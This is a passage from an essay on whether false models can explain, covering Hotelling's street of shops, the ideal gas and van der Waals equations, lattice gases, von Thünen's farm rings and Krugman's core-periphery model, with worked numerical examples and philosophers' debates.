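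*p*₂ = *c*(*l* − *a* − *b*)(*l* + (*b* − *a*)/3)

The new factor, *l* − *a* − *b*, is the distance between the shops, so both prices fall towards zero as the shops approach each other. B's profit becomes (*c*/2)(*l* − *a* − *b*)(*l* + (*b* − *a*)/3)², which falls as *b* rises. A's profit likewise falls as *a* rises. Each shop therefore gains by moving away from the other, and they end up at opposite ends of the street.

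Hotelling's numbers make the reversal easy to see. Set *c* at 1/30 in the new version, so that carrying a unit between the original shops costs 30, as it did before. At those locations the two versions then give exactly the same prices, 36 and 34, and the same sales and profits. They disagree about what happens when B moves:

| B's distance from its own end | B's profit if cost rises with distance | B's profit if cost rises with distance squared |
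|---|---|---|
| 0 | 567 | 586 |
| 1 (Hotelling's example) | 578 | 578 |
| 4 | 612.50 | 551 |
| 7 | 648 | 518 |

An economist with perfect records of what both shops charged and sold at their original locations could not tell from them which way B would want to move. In Rodrik's terms, the assumption about transport costs is critical, though it looks like a harmless detail. Squaring the distance is not a general solution either, because d'Aspremont and colleagues also found a case where costs rise ever more steeply with distance and no price equilibrium exists.

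Others have gone back to costs that rise in proportion to distance and let the shops vary their prices at random, which makes it harder for a rival to undercut them. Pitchik and Osborne (1987), in *Equilibrium in Hotelling's Model of Spatial Competition*, calculated that the shops then settle about 27 per cent of the way in from each end, close to where the public would want them. But *Hotelling was Right* (2013) points out that Pitchik and Osborne had modified one of Hotelling's assumptions, and proves that the original game has an equilibrium in which both shops choose the same location, so Hotelling's conclusion may be defensible, though not by the argument that convinced people of it.

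### A third shop, and customers who buy less

Hotelling expected a third seller to settle close to A or B, but not between them. But the seller left in the middle will not stay there. If all three charge the same fixed price, each cares only about how many customers it has, and no arrangement of the three is an equilibrium. If they stand together at the centre of a street of length 35, each gets about 11.7 customers, and any one of them can get nearly 17.5 by moving slightly to one side. If they stand apart, the two outer sellers gain by moving closer to the middle one, which keeps only half the customers between its neighbours. When the middle seller has few enough customers, it moves to the outside, and the process starts again.

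The assumption that customers buy the same amount at any price matters too. Hotelling wrote that if they buy less when the total cost is higher, B will stay some distance from A, though not as far away as the public would want. A small calculation supports this. If prices are fixed and equal on the street of 35, and each customer's purchases fall steadily from one unit at the shop's door to nothing at a distance of 17.5, the two shops settle a third of the way in from each end. A shop that moved slightly further towards the centre would gain some customers at the boundary and sell more to those in front of it, but it would lose exactly as much on the larger number behind it.

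Philosophers call changing assumptions one at a time in this way robustness analysis. It would have helped the model's defenders if the shops had stayed side by side. But whether the shops end up together, apart or with no stable location depends on details that Hotelling chose for convenience.

### Petrol stations and laboratory streets

Petrol stations make a good test because their products are so similar that location is one of the few ways they can differ. In *Maximum or Minimum Differentiation?*, Netz and Taylor (2002) studied how close stations in the Los Angeles area stood to their competitors. In the working-paper version, they measured competition by the number of stations in a market, the share that were independent and the share that belonged to the same brand, and they allowed for differences between neighbourhoods and between stations. Taylor's doctoral dissertation, *Essays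 in industrial organization with application to retail gasoline markets*, used detailed records on every station in the five counties of the Los Angeles Basin.

They found that stations stood further apart where there was more competition. They took this to mean that the wish to avoid a price war outweighs the wish to take a rival's customers. This is the opposite of Hotelling's conclusion and agrees with the version in which the shops move to the ends. The study cannot rule out every other reason for a station's location. Drivers may also be unusually quick to switch because they can read prices from the road, so sellers whose customers switch less readily, such as cider merchants, might have less to fear from a nearby rival.

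In a laboratory, researchers can fix everything except the sellers' choices. Bonein and Turolla (2023), in *Spatial competition with demand uncertainty*, had pairs of students act as sellers on a street of seven slots, with a simulated customer in each. The students chose their slots at the same time, saw each other's choice, and then set prices between 0 and 10 over five rounds. Transport cost one unit per slot, and no customer would pay more than 10 in total. In equilibrium, the sellers take the second and sixth slots and both charge 7.

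The students chose slots closer together than the theory predicts. Among the 108 who knew exactly where the customers were, the average gap between sellers was 1.01 slots. More than 55 per cent of their choices fell on the middle slot, and in over 32 per cent of the markets both sellers took it. Barreda-Tarrazona, García-Gallego and colleagues (2011) devised this version of the game in *An experiment on spatial competition with endogenous pricing*. They had also found sellers closer together than the theory predicts, and noted that a dislike of risk could account for it.

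Prices may be another reason. Two sellers in the same slot should have driven the price down to 1, but they charged 2.62 on average. Sellers four slots apart should have charged 7, but they averaged 4.67. Distance softened price competition, as the theory requires, but students gained much less by keeping apart than the theory predicts, and lost less by standing together.

Clustering is even stronger when sellers cannot compete on price. EconPort (2006), a teaching resource on experimental economics, summarises an experiment by Jamie Brown-Kruse and colleagues in which sellers overwhelmingly chose the centre. When they could send each other messages, most moved to the quarter points, which were better for both.

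In these experiments, sellers crowd together as Hotelling predicted, but Bonein and Turolla's did so in a game whose equilibrium keeps them apart. Hotelling's explanation is that sellers foresee the prices that will follow and choose their places accordingly, which does not describe what the students did. Two real shops could also stand side by side without their owners having reasoned this way.

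### Whether the parties converged

Hotelling also applied his model to American politics. Each party, he wrote, makes its platform as much like the other's as it can, and "real differences, if they ever exist, fade gradually with time". His example was the Democrats' gradual acceptance of protective tariffs. They did not need to fear losing convinced free-traders, who would still prefer them to the Republicans.

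The two parties in Congress have since moved apart. Political scientists place members on a scale from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) based on their votes on economic issues. CNS Maryland's *Congress disagreeing on funding isn't new, but statistically its members disagree more* (2025) reported that, by this measure, the parties were further apart than at any time in the last 80 years. Roll Call's *2025 sets new mark for partisanship on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that a majority of one party opposed a majority of the other in 85.3 per cent of roll-call votes in 2025, more than ten points above the previous record of 74.6 per cent, set in 2023.

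Votes in Congress are an imperfect test of Hotelling's claim, because they depend on what comes up for a vote. Of the 577 party-line votes that Republicans won in the Senate that year, Roll Call attributes 338 to nominations. Hotelling's claim was about what parties promise voters, and he reasoned from what a candidate does when facing a particular opponent.

Di Tella, Kotti and colleagues (2025) tested that reasoning in *Keep Your Enemies Closer*. They collected about 9,000 campaign websites of candidates for the US House of Representatives and the manifestos of 57,000 candidates in French elections, and used the words in each text to place it on a left-right scale. In the US, Democrats moved towards the centre by 0.33 standard deviations and Republicans by 0.42 between the primary, where candidates face rivals from their own party, and the general election.

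Candidates may move to the centre because they have more freedom once the primary is over, rather than in response to their opponent. Di Tella and colleagues therefore studied French contests in which the second and third candidates had nearly tied in the first round, so chance largely determined which of them faced the leader in the second. The leader's manifesto moved closer to the qualifier's than to that of the candidate who had narrowly missed out, by 0.46 standard deviations. Centrists moved left against a left-wing opponent and right against a right-wing one.

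The American data showed no such effect on ideology. A summary by the American Economic Association, *Moving toward the center* (2025), takes this to mean that politicians in a polarised two-party system rarely move towards their opponents. According to the working paper, however, the test could hardly have detected such an effect. A Republican is usually to the right of both Democrats who might have won a close primary, so any move to the left brings the Republican nearer to both by the same amount.

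So candidates feel the pull that Hotelling described, but the parties did not converge. Party discipline, candidates' own convictions, the threat of a new party, and voters who stay at home when the choices are too similar could all keep them apart. Those voters correspond to customers who buy less from a distant shop, while Hotelling's free-traders, who vote Democratic whatever the party does, correspond to customers who buy the same amount at any price.

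### Reiss's conclusion

This evidence matters most for the claim that economic models explain. Hotelling's model can account for two shops standing side by side, but in a slightly different and equally artificial model, the same owners have a reason to keep apart. Anyone using Hotelling's model to explain the location of a particular pair of shops needs independent evidence of what the owners stood to gain by moving.

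Reiss kept the claim that economic models explain. He rejected the defence that Hotelling's model isolates one real tendency, because many of its false assumptions do more than remove disturbances. He was also not persuaded that a model can explain without being true. He therefore accepted all three claims and concluded that the paradox is "genuine and likely to stay".

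## Gases and fluids: how physics explains with false models

Physicists make assumptions about gases that are at least as strange as Hotelling's about customers. In the model behind the ideal gas law, molecules have no size and exert no forces on one another. No gas is like this, but physicists can work out how large the law's error will be for a given gas in a given container.

The law is *PV* = *nRT*, where *P* is the pressure, *V* the volume, *n* the amount of gas in moles, *T* the temperature above absolute zero and *R* a constant. It implies Boyle's law, that halving the volume doubles the pressure if the temperature stays the same. The van der Waals equation corrects both false assumptions:

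(*P* + *an*²/*V*²)(*V* − *nb*) = *nRT*

The constant *b* allows for the space the molecules take up, which leaves them less room to move in and so raises the pressure. The constant *a* allows for their attraction to one another, which lowers it. For carbon dioxide, *a* is about 3.64 bar litre² per mole² and *b* about 0.0427 litres per mole. For one mole, or 44 grams, the two equations give these pressures:

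| Volume and temperature | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals | Error of the ideal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 litres, 300 K | 0.998 bar | 0.994 bar | 0.4% too high |
| 10 litres, 300 K | 2.49 bar | 2.47 bar | 1% too high |
| 0.5 litres, 300 K | 49.9 bar | 40.0 bar | 25% too high |
| 0.5 litres, 1,000 K | 166 bar | 167 bar | 0.6% too low |

The false assumptions hardly matter in the first row, which is close to ordinary room conditions, but they matter a great deal when the gas is held in half a litre at the same temperature.

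At 1,000 K the ideal law again predicts the pressure well, even in half a litre, but for a different reason. The molecules' size alone would raise the pressure by about 9 per cent, and their attraction would lower it by nearly as much, so the errors from ignoring them almost cancel. Someone who checked only the predicted pressure might conclude that neither assumption mattered.

The van der Waals equation is itself an idealisation, because it treats molecules as hard spheres. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that it can still justify the ideal gas law. Nobody has a complete and true description of a gas to compare the law with. It is enough to show that the law comes close to a more realistic equation under stated conditions, here low pressure and high temperature. They call the van der Waals equation more realistic because it fits measurements of real gases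 better and predicts that a gas can condense into a liquid, which an ideal gas never does.

### Falsehoods that mark what makes no difference

The obvious reason to keep the ideal gas law is its simplicity. The philosopher Michael Strevens thinks its false assumptions also carry information. In *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, he writes that idealisations "call attention to factors that are explanatorily irrelevant". When a physicist explains Boyle's law with molecules of no size, the reader learns from this false assumption that collisions between molecules play no part in the explanation.

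Strevens tests whether a cause belongs in an explanation by removing it from a correct causal model of the system. If the model no longer implies the outcome, that cause is a difference-maker. The best explanation contains only difference-makers, and an idealised explanation adds deliberate falsehoods about some of the causes that make no difference.

This account keeps the truth requirement. Strevens takes the false statement "molecules have no size" to convey that their size makes no difference to Boyle's law, and that claim can be true. The idea is close to Musgrave's negligibility assumption and to Mäki's view that economists use idealisations to isolate one cause.

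Whether a factor makes a difference depends on what one wants to explain. Collisions between molecules barely affect the pressure of a thin gas, but they are why a smell takes a while to cross a still room, even though air molecules travel at hundreds of metres a second. It also depends on how exact the explanation has to be. *Idealisations in Economics*, a blog post that uses Strevens's ideas to defend some of Friedman's, points out that a factor can matter to the exact value of a quantity but not to its rough value. The size of the molecules, for example, always matters if the pressure has to be right to enough decimal places.

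Strevens also applies his account to biology. Two copies of the sickle-cell gene cause severe anaemia, but one copy gives considerable protection against malaria, which is why the gene persists where malaria is common. Some biologists derive the model for this explanation by assuming an infinitely large population, in which chance has no effect on how common a gene becomes. If each member of the next generation has a 60 per cent chance of carrying some gene, the actual share in a population of 10 will typically miss 60 per cent by about 15 percentage points. With 1,000 members it will miss by about 1.5 points, and the gap keeps shrinking as the population grows. Strevens interprets the infinite population as a way of saying that chance is irrelevant to the gene's survival.

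### Whether a model has a true part

Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, objects to the assumption, which Strevens shares with many other philosophers, that a successful model has an accurate part, which matches the difference-makers, and an inaccurate part, which distorts only what is irrelevant. He argues that false assumptions pervade the ideal gas model, because the mathematics that produces the law would not apply without them.

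A derivation makes the objection easier to judge. Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, start from the partition function, a sum over every state that the gas can be in:

*Z* = Σ *e*^(−*E*/*kT*)

Here *E* is the energy of a state and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. If the *N* molecules do not interact, this sum splits into a product of *N* identical factors, one per molecule. Each factor is proportional to the volume, so *Z* equals *V*^*N* multiplied by terms that do not depend on volume. The pressure is *kT* times the rate at which the logarithm of *Z* changes with volume. The logarithm contains *N* ln *V*, whose rate of change is *N*/*V*, so *P* = *NkT*/*V*. This is the ideal gas law, since *Nk* equals *nR*.

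If the molecules interact, a complicated sum over all their positions replaces the factor *V*^*N*, and the short derivation fails. Doyle and colleagues add that the assumption that they don't interact is inconsistent with the rest of the model, because molecules have to interact a little for the gas to settle into a state with a definite temperature and pressure.

The gas law is not Rice's best example, although he is right that nobody can remove the false assumption and keep the rest of this derivation. The van der Waals equation corrects for the size of the molecules and their attraction in separate terms, and it reduces to the ideal law when both constants are zero. Luo and Chua accept that some models have assumptions too entangled to correct individually, but contrast those models with this one. Correcting the assumptions one at a time also shows that the agreement at 1,000 K is accidental,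 which correcting both together would hide.

Rice's second objection is that idealisations often distort the difference-makers themselves. He notes that chance affects every real population, so a model that assumes an infinite population leaves out something that matters. Chance does matter to the exact share of people who carry a gene, but it matters much less to Strevens's question of why the sickle-cell gene has not died out.

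Boiling is a harder case because a perfectly sharp change from liquid to gas appears in the calculations only if the number of molecules is infinite. For any finite number, the quantities that physicists calculate from the partition function change smoothly with temperature. Rice (2018) argues in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* that assuming an infinite number misrepresents the process that causes the phase change. Luo and Chua side with John Norton and others, who hold that a large but finite number of molecules is enough to account for what people observe. If so, the change in a real kettle is very close to perfectly sharp, but not exactly so.

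### A fluid made of dots on a grid

Rice's positive view grew out of work with the philosopher Robert Batterman. Their main example is a lattice gas, a computer model in which dots move in any of six directions along the lines of a hexagonal grid. At each step, every dot moves to the neighbouring point in its direction of motion. When dots meet at a point and their momenta add up to zero, they collide and turn through 60 degrees.

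Real fluids contain no such dots. But when physicists run the model with a great many of them and average over patches of the grid, the result flows much as a fluid does. In both the lattice gas and a liquid flowing smoothly through a pipe, the flow is fastest along the middle, and its speed falls towards the walls in the shape of a parabola.

Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that the model explains this because there is an account of why the differences between the dots and real molecules do not matter, not because it has features in common with water or oil. Physicists can obtain such an account through renormalisation, in which they replace each small block of a system with an average, treat the averages as a new system, and repeat. This removes many details, so systems that started out very different can end up the same. Physicists say that such systems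 belong to one universality class.

The members of the lattice gas's class share three features: what happens at a point depends only on its surroundings, momentum and the number of particles are conserved, and the system has a certain symmetry. Batterman and Rice treat these features as a by-product of the analysis. They argue that merely listing them would not explain why they are necessary, why everything else is irrelevant, or why such different fluids have them.

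Marc Lange replied with three objections in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015). First, if the model explains the fluid because both belong to the same class, then the fluid should equally explain the model, which no physicist would accept. Second, belonging to the class is itself a feature that the model and the fluid share, so the account may turn out to be the kind that Batterman and Rice reject. Third, an explanation of a fluid's behaviour by its symmetry can be complete without explaining where the symmetry comes from.

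The history of lattice gases gives Lange some support on the second point. An earlier version used a square grid, and its large-scale flow depended on the direction of the grid lines, which does not happen in water. Physicists needed the extra symmetry of the hexagonal grid to remove this dependence, so the model has to get symmetry right even though it is wrong about nearly everything else.

*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, a defence of Batterman and Rice, answers that Lange has mistaken their question, which is why many different fluids flow alike, not why one particular fluid flows as it does. The demonstration that the details are irrelevant explains the shared pattern, so neither the model nor the fluid explains the other. This disposes of the objection about symmetry between the two, but if the model is not what explains, its falsehood is no evidence that false accounts can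 explain.

### Elgin and Potochnik on truth

Catherine Elgin (not Mehmet Elgin, who wrote about harmless idealisations) argues more directly that understanding does not require truth. She calls useful idealisations "felicitous falsehoods". An ideal gas could not exist, but it displays a relation between pressure, volume and temperature that is hard to see in real gases, much as a paint shop's sample card displays a colour without resembling a wall. Doyle and colleagues defend her conclusion but correct one detail. The falsehoods are in the model from which physicists derive the ideal gas law, because the law itself does not refer to molecules.

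Some of Elgin's critics reply that understanding comes from a truth about the falsehood, namely that it is approximately true. Doyle and colleagues find this unconvincing. "It is three o'clock" is approximately true at 3:01, but they see no similar sense in which molecules almost fail to interact, since more than a few of them do interact.

Their most striking example is helium. If physicists treat liquid helium as a gas of non-interacting atoms, quantum theory predicts that it will change into a new state at 3.3 K. Helium does change, but at 2.17 K, becoming a superfluid, a liquid that can flow without friction. The predicted temperature is about 50 per cent too high and the assumption is far from true of a liquid, yet the model correctly predicts that a change occurs.

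This shows that a false model can guide research, but not that it can explain superfluidity. By the physicist Lev Landau's criterion for frictionless flow, atoms that did not interact would not form a superfluid, so the forces the model leaves out are among the difference-makers.

Doyle and colleagues also face the difficulty Cartwright raised with her lemon tree. They admit that it sounds incoherent to say that an infection explains a cough when there is no infection. They answer that scientists may use "explain" differently from other people, because only scientists regularly use idealisations. But a doctor who attributes a cough to an infection is also giving a scientific explanation, and is still wrong if there is no infection.

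Angela Potochnik argues that the world is too complicated for human minds to represent all of it accurately, so scientists look for causal patterns, regular ways in which some things depend on others. She holds that idealisations, which she calls rampant and unchecked, help scientists see these patterns, and that scientists often don't intend to remove them later. She concludes that science aims at understanding rather than truth.

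However, Rice reports that she requires a causal explanation to account for all the significant influences on an event, though she allows many ways of doing this without describing each influence accurately. The research programme determines which pattern is of interest, but not whether a particular gas fits it. For example, the pattern that halving a gas's volume doubles its pressure holds closely for a mole of carbon dioxide at 300 K that starts at 25 litres, but poorly for one that starts at half a litre. By the van der Waals equation, halving the volume multiplies the pressure by 1.99 in the first case and by only about 1.55 in the second.

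For Potochnik, then, a model's statements can be false, but the dependence it displays must hold in the target, at least roughly. Luo and Chua also dispute her claim that idealisations go unchecked. Her claim is correct if checking means proving that everything a model leaves out is unimportant, which nobody does. But physicists often check whether a model works well enough for a given purpose and over a given range.

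### Explaining with a model and explaining after using one

All these positions assume that the model is part of the explanation. Lawler and Sullivan question this in *Model Explanation versus Model-Induced Explanation*. They define a model explanation as one whose core is identical to the core of the model's content. A model-induced explanation is one that scientists reach by building or using a model, and it need not contain any of the model's falsehoods.

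One of their examples concerns honeybees, which often leave a patch of flowers before filling their crops, the sacs in which they carry nectar. Biologists explain this by saying that bees maximise the energy they gain relative to the energy they spend, rather than the rate at which they collect energy. They reached this explanation using a model that assumes an arbitrarily large population with no overlap between generations, but neither assumption appears in the explanation.

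They treat the lattice gas in the same way. If membership of a universality class explains why different fluids flow alike, then the explanation rests on a fact about the fluids, not about the model's dots on a grid. It also leaves open why the flow in a pipe has a parabolic profile at all.

The same distinction applies to Boyle's law. When the volume of a thin gas halves, its molecules strike each square centimetre of the walls about twice as often, so the pressure doubles. This explanation is very nearly true of carbon dioxide in 25 litres, and it does not include the claim that the molecules have no size.

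Lawler and Sullivan's conclusion depends partly on their definition, because few idealised models could have a core identical to that of a true explanation. They also admit that they have no full account of what a core is. Yet their distinction removes much of the reason to abandon the truth requirement, because scientists can learn something true from a false model and then use it to explain. They still need a reason to believe that what they learned is true of the target.

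### What physicists know about the error

For a gas, that reason comes from knowing the range in which the model works and having measured its error. At 300 K, the ideal gas law's fractional error for a mole of carbon dioxide is roughly 0.1 divided by the volume in litres, as long as the volume is large. An engineer who can tolerate a one per cent error therefore needs a volume of at least about ten litres, and can work this out before filling the container. The calculation uses constants that physicists have measured, and the engineer can check the result with a pressure gauge.

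A small measured error is not enough by itself to make a model explanatory. In Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, the electron follows a definite orbit around the nucleus, which it does not do in a real atom. Luo and Chua note that physicists adopted the model largely because it gave a value close to the measured one for the Rydberg constant, which fixes the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits.

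Economic models can have a known range in one sense. D'Aspremont and colleagues worked out exactly how far apart Hotelling's shops must be for their prices to settle, but this result is about shops in the model and does not show how far a real street can differ from Hotelling's before his conclusion fails. Changing one assumption about transport costs reversed that conclusion rather than making it slightly inaccurate.

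Economists sometimes measure the error too, as DellaVigna and Gentzkow did for supermarket prices. But their estimates are for particular American chains, and other chains may set prices differently, whereas *a* and *b* are the same for every cylinder of carbon dioxide.

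## Farm rings around a city: whether a false model can be true about one mechanism

Engineers can work out how far off the ideal gas law will be because physicists have a better equation to compare it with. Economists rarely have one, so anyone who defends a false economic model needs another reason to think it gets something right. In *Models and the locus of their truth*, Mäki uses a model of farming to argue that a false model can get something right. Johann Heinrich von Thünen, a landowner in northern Germany, published the farming model in *The Isolated State* in 1826. Some call it the first economic model, and textbooks still include it.

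### Vegetables near the town, grain farther out

Von Thünen asked his readers to imagine a very large town in the middle of a fertile plain. The plain has no navigable river or canal and no other town, and its soil is equally good everywhere. Far from the town, the fields end at a wilderness that cuts the state off from the rest of the world. Mäki lists sixteen assumptions behind the simplest version of the model, some of which later writers added. For example, the town has no width, farmers know everything relevant and maximise their revenue, and transport costs are proportional to distance.

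In these conditions, farming settles into rings around the town. Milk, fruit and vegetables come from the innermost land because they spoil quickly. Firewood and timber also come from nearby because they are heavy for their value. Grain keeps better than milk and weighs less for its value than wood, so farmers grow it farther out. Livestock occupy the outermost ring, since animals can walk to market.

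Later economists derive the rings from a formula for rent, meaning the most that a farmer can afford to pay for a hectare of land. Let *Y* be the yield in tonnes per hectare, *m* the margin between the price of a tonne in town and the cost of growing it, *t* the cost of carrying a tonne one kilometre, and *d* the distance to town. Then

rent = *Ym* − *Ytd*.

Suppose a hectare produces ten tonnes of vegetables with a margin of 50 a tonne, or one tonne of grain with a margin of 200, and that carrying a tonne costs 1 per kilometre. The rent is then 500 − 10*d* for vegetables and 200 − *d* for grain. Landlords let each field to whoever offers more:

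| Distance from town | Rent from vegetables | Rent from grain | Crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 500 | 200 | Vegetables |
| 20 km | 300 | 180 | Vegetables |
| 33.3 km | 167 | 167 | Either |
| 50 km | 0 | 150 | Grain |
| 200 km | None | 0 | None beyond here |

The boundary lies where the two rents are equal, at 300/9 = 33.3 kilometres. Vegetable growers could still make a small profit just beyond it, but grain farmers outbid them. Farming stops at 200 kilometres, where the cost of transporting grain equals its margin.

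Von Thünen also drew a version with a river. If boats halve the cost of transport, the rents along the river become 500 − 5*d* and 200 − 0.5*d*. The boundary there moves out to 66.7 kilometres and the limit of farming to 400, so the vegetable ring stretches into a long strip on either side of the river, but the order of the crops stays the same.

Other changes can hide the rings altogether. Suppose the soil within 20 kilometres of the town is so bad for vegetables that a hectare yields only three tonnes, while grain grows there as well as anywhere. Vegetables would bring a rent of 150 − 3*d* on this land, and grain would bring a higher rent everywhere on it. Farmers would grow grain nearest the town, vegetables from 20 to 33.3 kilometres, and grain again beyond that. Halving the cost of transport would still move the outer edge of the vegetables to 66.7 kilometres. The map no longer looks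 like von Thünen's, but distance affects rent exactly as it did before.

### Where Britain's food came from

The geographer Richard Peet tested the rings in 1969 on a much larger scale, with London as the town and the countries that exported farm products to Britain as the plain. In the early 1830s, these imports came from an average of about 1,800 miles away. Just before the First World War, after railways and steamships had made transport much cheaper, the average was about 5,900 miles. Fruit and vegetables then came from about 1,900 miles away, wheat from nearly 6,000, and wool and hides from nearly 11,000.

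The zones are roughly in von Thünen's order, and they moved outwards as his model implies. But British demand was also growing, and higher prices would have moved them outwards too. In the example above, raising the margin on vegetables from 50 to 60 moves the boundary from 33.3 to 44.4 kilometres with no change in the cost of transport. Peet's figures therefore fit the model, but we can't tell from them how much of the expansion was due to cheaper transport. Mäki writes that farmland around a single town often forms rough zones, some fairly close to the rings and others hardly recognisable.

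### The part of the model that may be true

Mäki chose this model because it seemed so unlikely to be true. Nearly all its assumptions are false of real farmland, and so is its pattern of neat circles. He rejects the popular view that economists can get closer to the truth only by correcting the assumptions one at a time, adding uneven soil, then a second town, then farmers who make mistakes. But he agrees that they need to do this to learn some things, such as what a particular region will look like.

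Mäki argues that the model's false assumptions serve the same purpose as controls in a laboratory. Assuming that there are no rivers and that the soil is uniform removes the effects of rivers and soil differences, leaving only the effect of distance. Philosophers call this strategy isolation. Distance raises the cost of transport, which lowers the rent farmers can pay to grow each crop and so determines what they grow. Mäki calls this the Thünen mechanism. The model as a whole is false of any real region, but it is true about the mechanism if distance affects real farmland in the same way, even where other causes hide the result.

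Von Thünen gave much the same defence. He asked readers to accept his imaginary assumptions because they let him study "a factor whose operation we see but dimly in reality", where it is always in conflict with other factors.

Resembling something is not enough to make a model true of it. Von Thünen's rings look more like the ripples around a pebble dropped in a pond than like any farmland, but he was modelling farmland. For Mäki, a model represents its target only because someone uses it for a purpose, and that person has to supply what he calls a commentary, which says which parts of the model to compare with the world. In his reply to Reiss, Mäki makes the same point about the hydraulic machine that Phillips and Newlyn built. The quantity and speed of its water stand for something in the economy, but its wetness does not, so the model isn't wrong just because money isn't wet.

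This explains how a model could be false in many ways and still be right about something. But as Lemmens points out in *On the Explanation Paradox*, if modellers decide which parts are relevant, they can call any false assumption irrelevant. The commentary records what von Thünen wanted his model to be right about, but whether he succeeded depends on what real farms are like.

Grüne-Yanoff makes a different objection in *Isolation Is Not Characteristic of Models* (2011). An experimenter starts with a real environment and removes disturbances, whereas a modeller usually makes up assumptions and only later looks for something real to apply them to. This is less true of von Thünen than of most modellers, since he took many of his figures from his own estate's accounts. Grüne-Yanoff also objects that models often idealise the very mechanism they are supposed to isolate. Von Thünen, and later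 Hotelling, did this by making transport cost exactly proportional to distance.

### Galileo's falling bodies and Hotelling's street

Mäki's comparison with experiments goes back to Galileo, who noted that bodies of different weights fall at very different speeds in water but at nearly the same speed in air. He inferred that they would fall at the same speed in a void, where nothing would resist them. Philosophers call an assumption Galilean if it removes a disturbing cause in this way.

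Reiss argues that few of the assumptions in economic models are Galilean, and he gives three differences. Galileo could leave air resistance out, while economists usually have to write their assumptions into the model. Air resistance is also a matter of degree, but many economic assumptions choose between kinds of thing, such as a monopoly or a competitive market. Finally, air resistance has a natural zero, at which it has no effect, whereas a straight line is one possible relation between transport costs and distance, and it affects the result as much as any other would.

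Mäki found this passage hard to follow and replied by going through Hotelling's assumptions. Putting the shops on a line removes the influence of every other direction. Making transport costs proportional to distance removes loading costs and the effect of congestion. Assuming that customers buy the same amount at any price removes the effect of price on demand.

Mäki is right about the assumption that customers buy the same amount however far away the shop is. If they bought less from a distant shop, the owners would have a reason to stay apart, and Hotelling's assumption removes that reason just as a vacuum removes air resistance. Mäki's reply works less well for transport costs. Removing loading and congestion leaves a cost that rises with distance, but does not determine whether it rises in a straight line or ever more steeply. Hotelling had to choose between the two, and his result depended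 on which he chose.

Nancy Cartwright agrees with Mäki that a model can in principle isolate one cause, but she has a related worry. A physicist who has removed the disturbances can usually work out what happens next from well-established laws. Economists have few such principles, so they add further assumptions about the model's structure until they can derive a result. Cartwright calls such models overconstrained. Ruge (2023), in *Understanding with economic models*, summarises her concern that the extra assumptions set the model's overall structure, which drives its results. A result may then reflect the extra assumptions more than the cause.

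Reiss concludes that nobody can tell by inspecting an economic model which of its assumptions produce the result, so nobody knows where to look for the truth in it. Mäki answers that Reiss has changed the subject from whether a model can be true to whether anyone can find out that it is true. The paradox claims that economic models are false, and the difficulty of finding out whether they are true is no evidence for that claim.

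The distinction is sound, and it weakens the claim that all economic models are false. But people who say a model explains something usually mean they have good reason to believe it, and the possibility that it contains a truth is not such a reason. Mäki says he aims to defend only that possibility.

### Changing the assumptions that only make the mathematics easier

Robustness analysis, which showed how fragile Hotelling's result is, can also be used to look for the true part of a model. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) defend the method in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* by distinguishing three kinds of assumption.

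- *Substantial assumptions* describe the mechanism that interests the modeller. Economists hope that these are realistic.
- *Galilean assumptions* remove other causes.
- *Tractability assumptions* make the mathematics possible. They are usually false, and economists hope that this does not matter.

Kuorikoski and colleagues argue that a result's dependence on an assumption is a problem only when the assumption was made for tractability. We should expect a result to change when the mechanism changes or a new cause is added. But if it changes when one convenient formula replaces another, the formula may have produced it.

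Von Thünen's rings pass a test of this kind. Suppose the cost of carrying a tonne rises with the square of the distance and equals the original cost at 50 kilometres. The rents become 500 − 0.2*d*² and 200 − 0.02*d*². The boundary moves to 40.8 kilometres and the limit of farming shrinks to 100, but vegetables are still nearest the town. The order of the rings stays the same for any transport cost that rises with distance and is equal for a tonne of either crop. If carrying a tonne costs *T*, vegetables bring 500 − 10*T* and grain 200 − *T*, so vegetables bring more where *T* is below 33.3, and grain brings more from there until *T* reaches 200.

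The straight line therefore affects where the boundary falls but not which crop is nearer. The rings do depend on the yields and margins. If vegetables brought in less than grain even at the edge of town, nobody would grow them.

Kuorikoski and colleagues compare this kind of test with measuring the same thing by independent methods. Physicists came to believe in molecules partly because many different experiments gave the same value for Avogadro's constant, the number of molecules in a mole. The experiments had different weaknesses, so their results were unlikely to agree by accident. The biologist Richard Levins had applied the same idea to models when he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

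An example with invented figures shows why independence matters. Suppose an economist thinks a result is equally likely to come from the mechanism or from a convenient assumption. If it comes from the mechanism, a version of the model with a different convenient assumption will give the same result nine times out of ten; if it comes from the assumption, that version will do so half the time. One success raises the probability that the mechanism is responsible from 50 to 64 per cent, and five independent successes raise it to 95 per cent. But if all five versions share the same flaw, the last four successes add no evidence, and the probability stays at 64 per cent.

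### Why factories gather in one region

Kuorikoski and colleagues illustrate their account with models of why industry concentrates in some places and not others. The best known is Paul Krugman's core-periphery model of 1991. It has two regions with the same number of farmers, who cannot move. Factory workers can move, and they go where their wages buy more. Each factory makes its own variety of good, and economies of scale lead it to produce in one region and ship to the other. The model treats the cost of transporting these goods as the loss of part of each shipment on the way, like ice melting from an iceberg. It assumes that farm products cost nothing to transport.

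A factory gains from being near most of its customers, and workers gain from living near most of the factories because they pay for less transport. Both effects draw industry together. The farmers in the other region give factories a reason to spread out, since a factory that moved there could sell to them without shipping anything.

To see which side wins, suppose all the factories are already in one region and one of them considers leaving. Let *T* be the share of a shipment that arrives, *μ* the share of income that people spend on manufactured goods, and *σ* a measure of how readily they switch between varieties. The factory's sales after the move, divided by the sales it would need to break even, are

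½*T*^(*μσ*) × [(1 + *μ*)*T*^(*σ*−1) + (1 − *μ*)*T*^(1−*σ*)].

With *μ* = 0.3 and *σ* = 4, if half of each shipment is lost, the ratio is 1.25. The factory gains by leaving, so industry will not stay in one region. If only a quarter is lost, the ratio is 0.78 and the factory stays. Cheaper transport therefore allows one region to hold all the industry.

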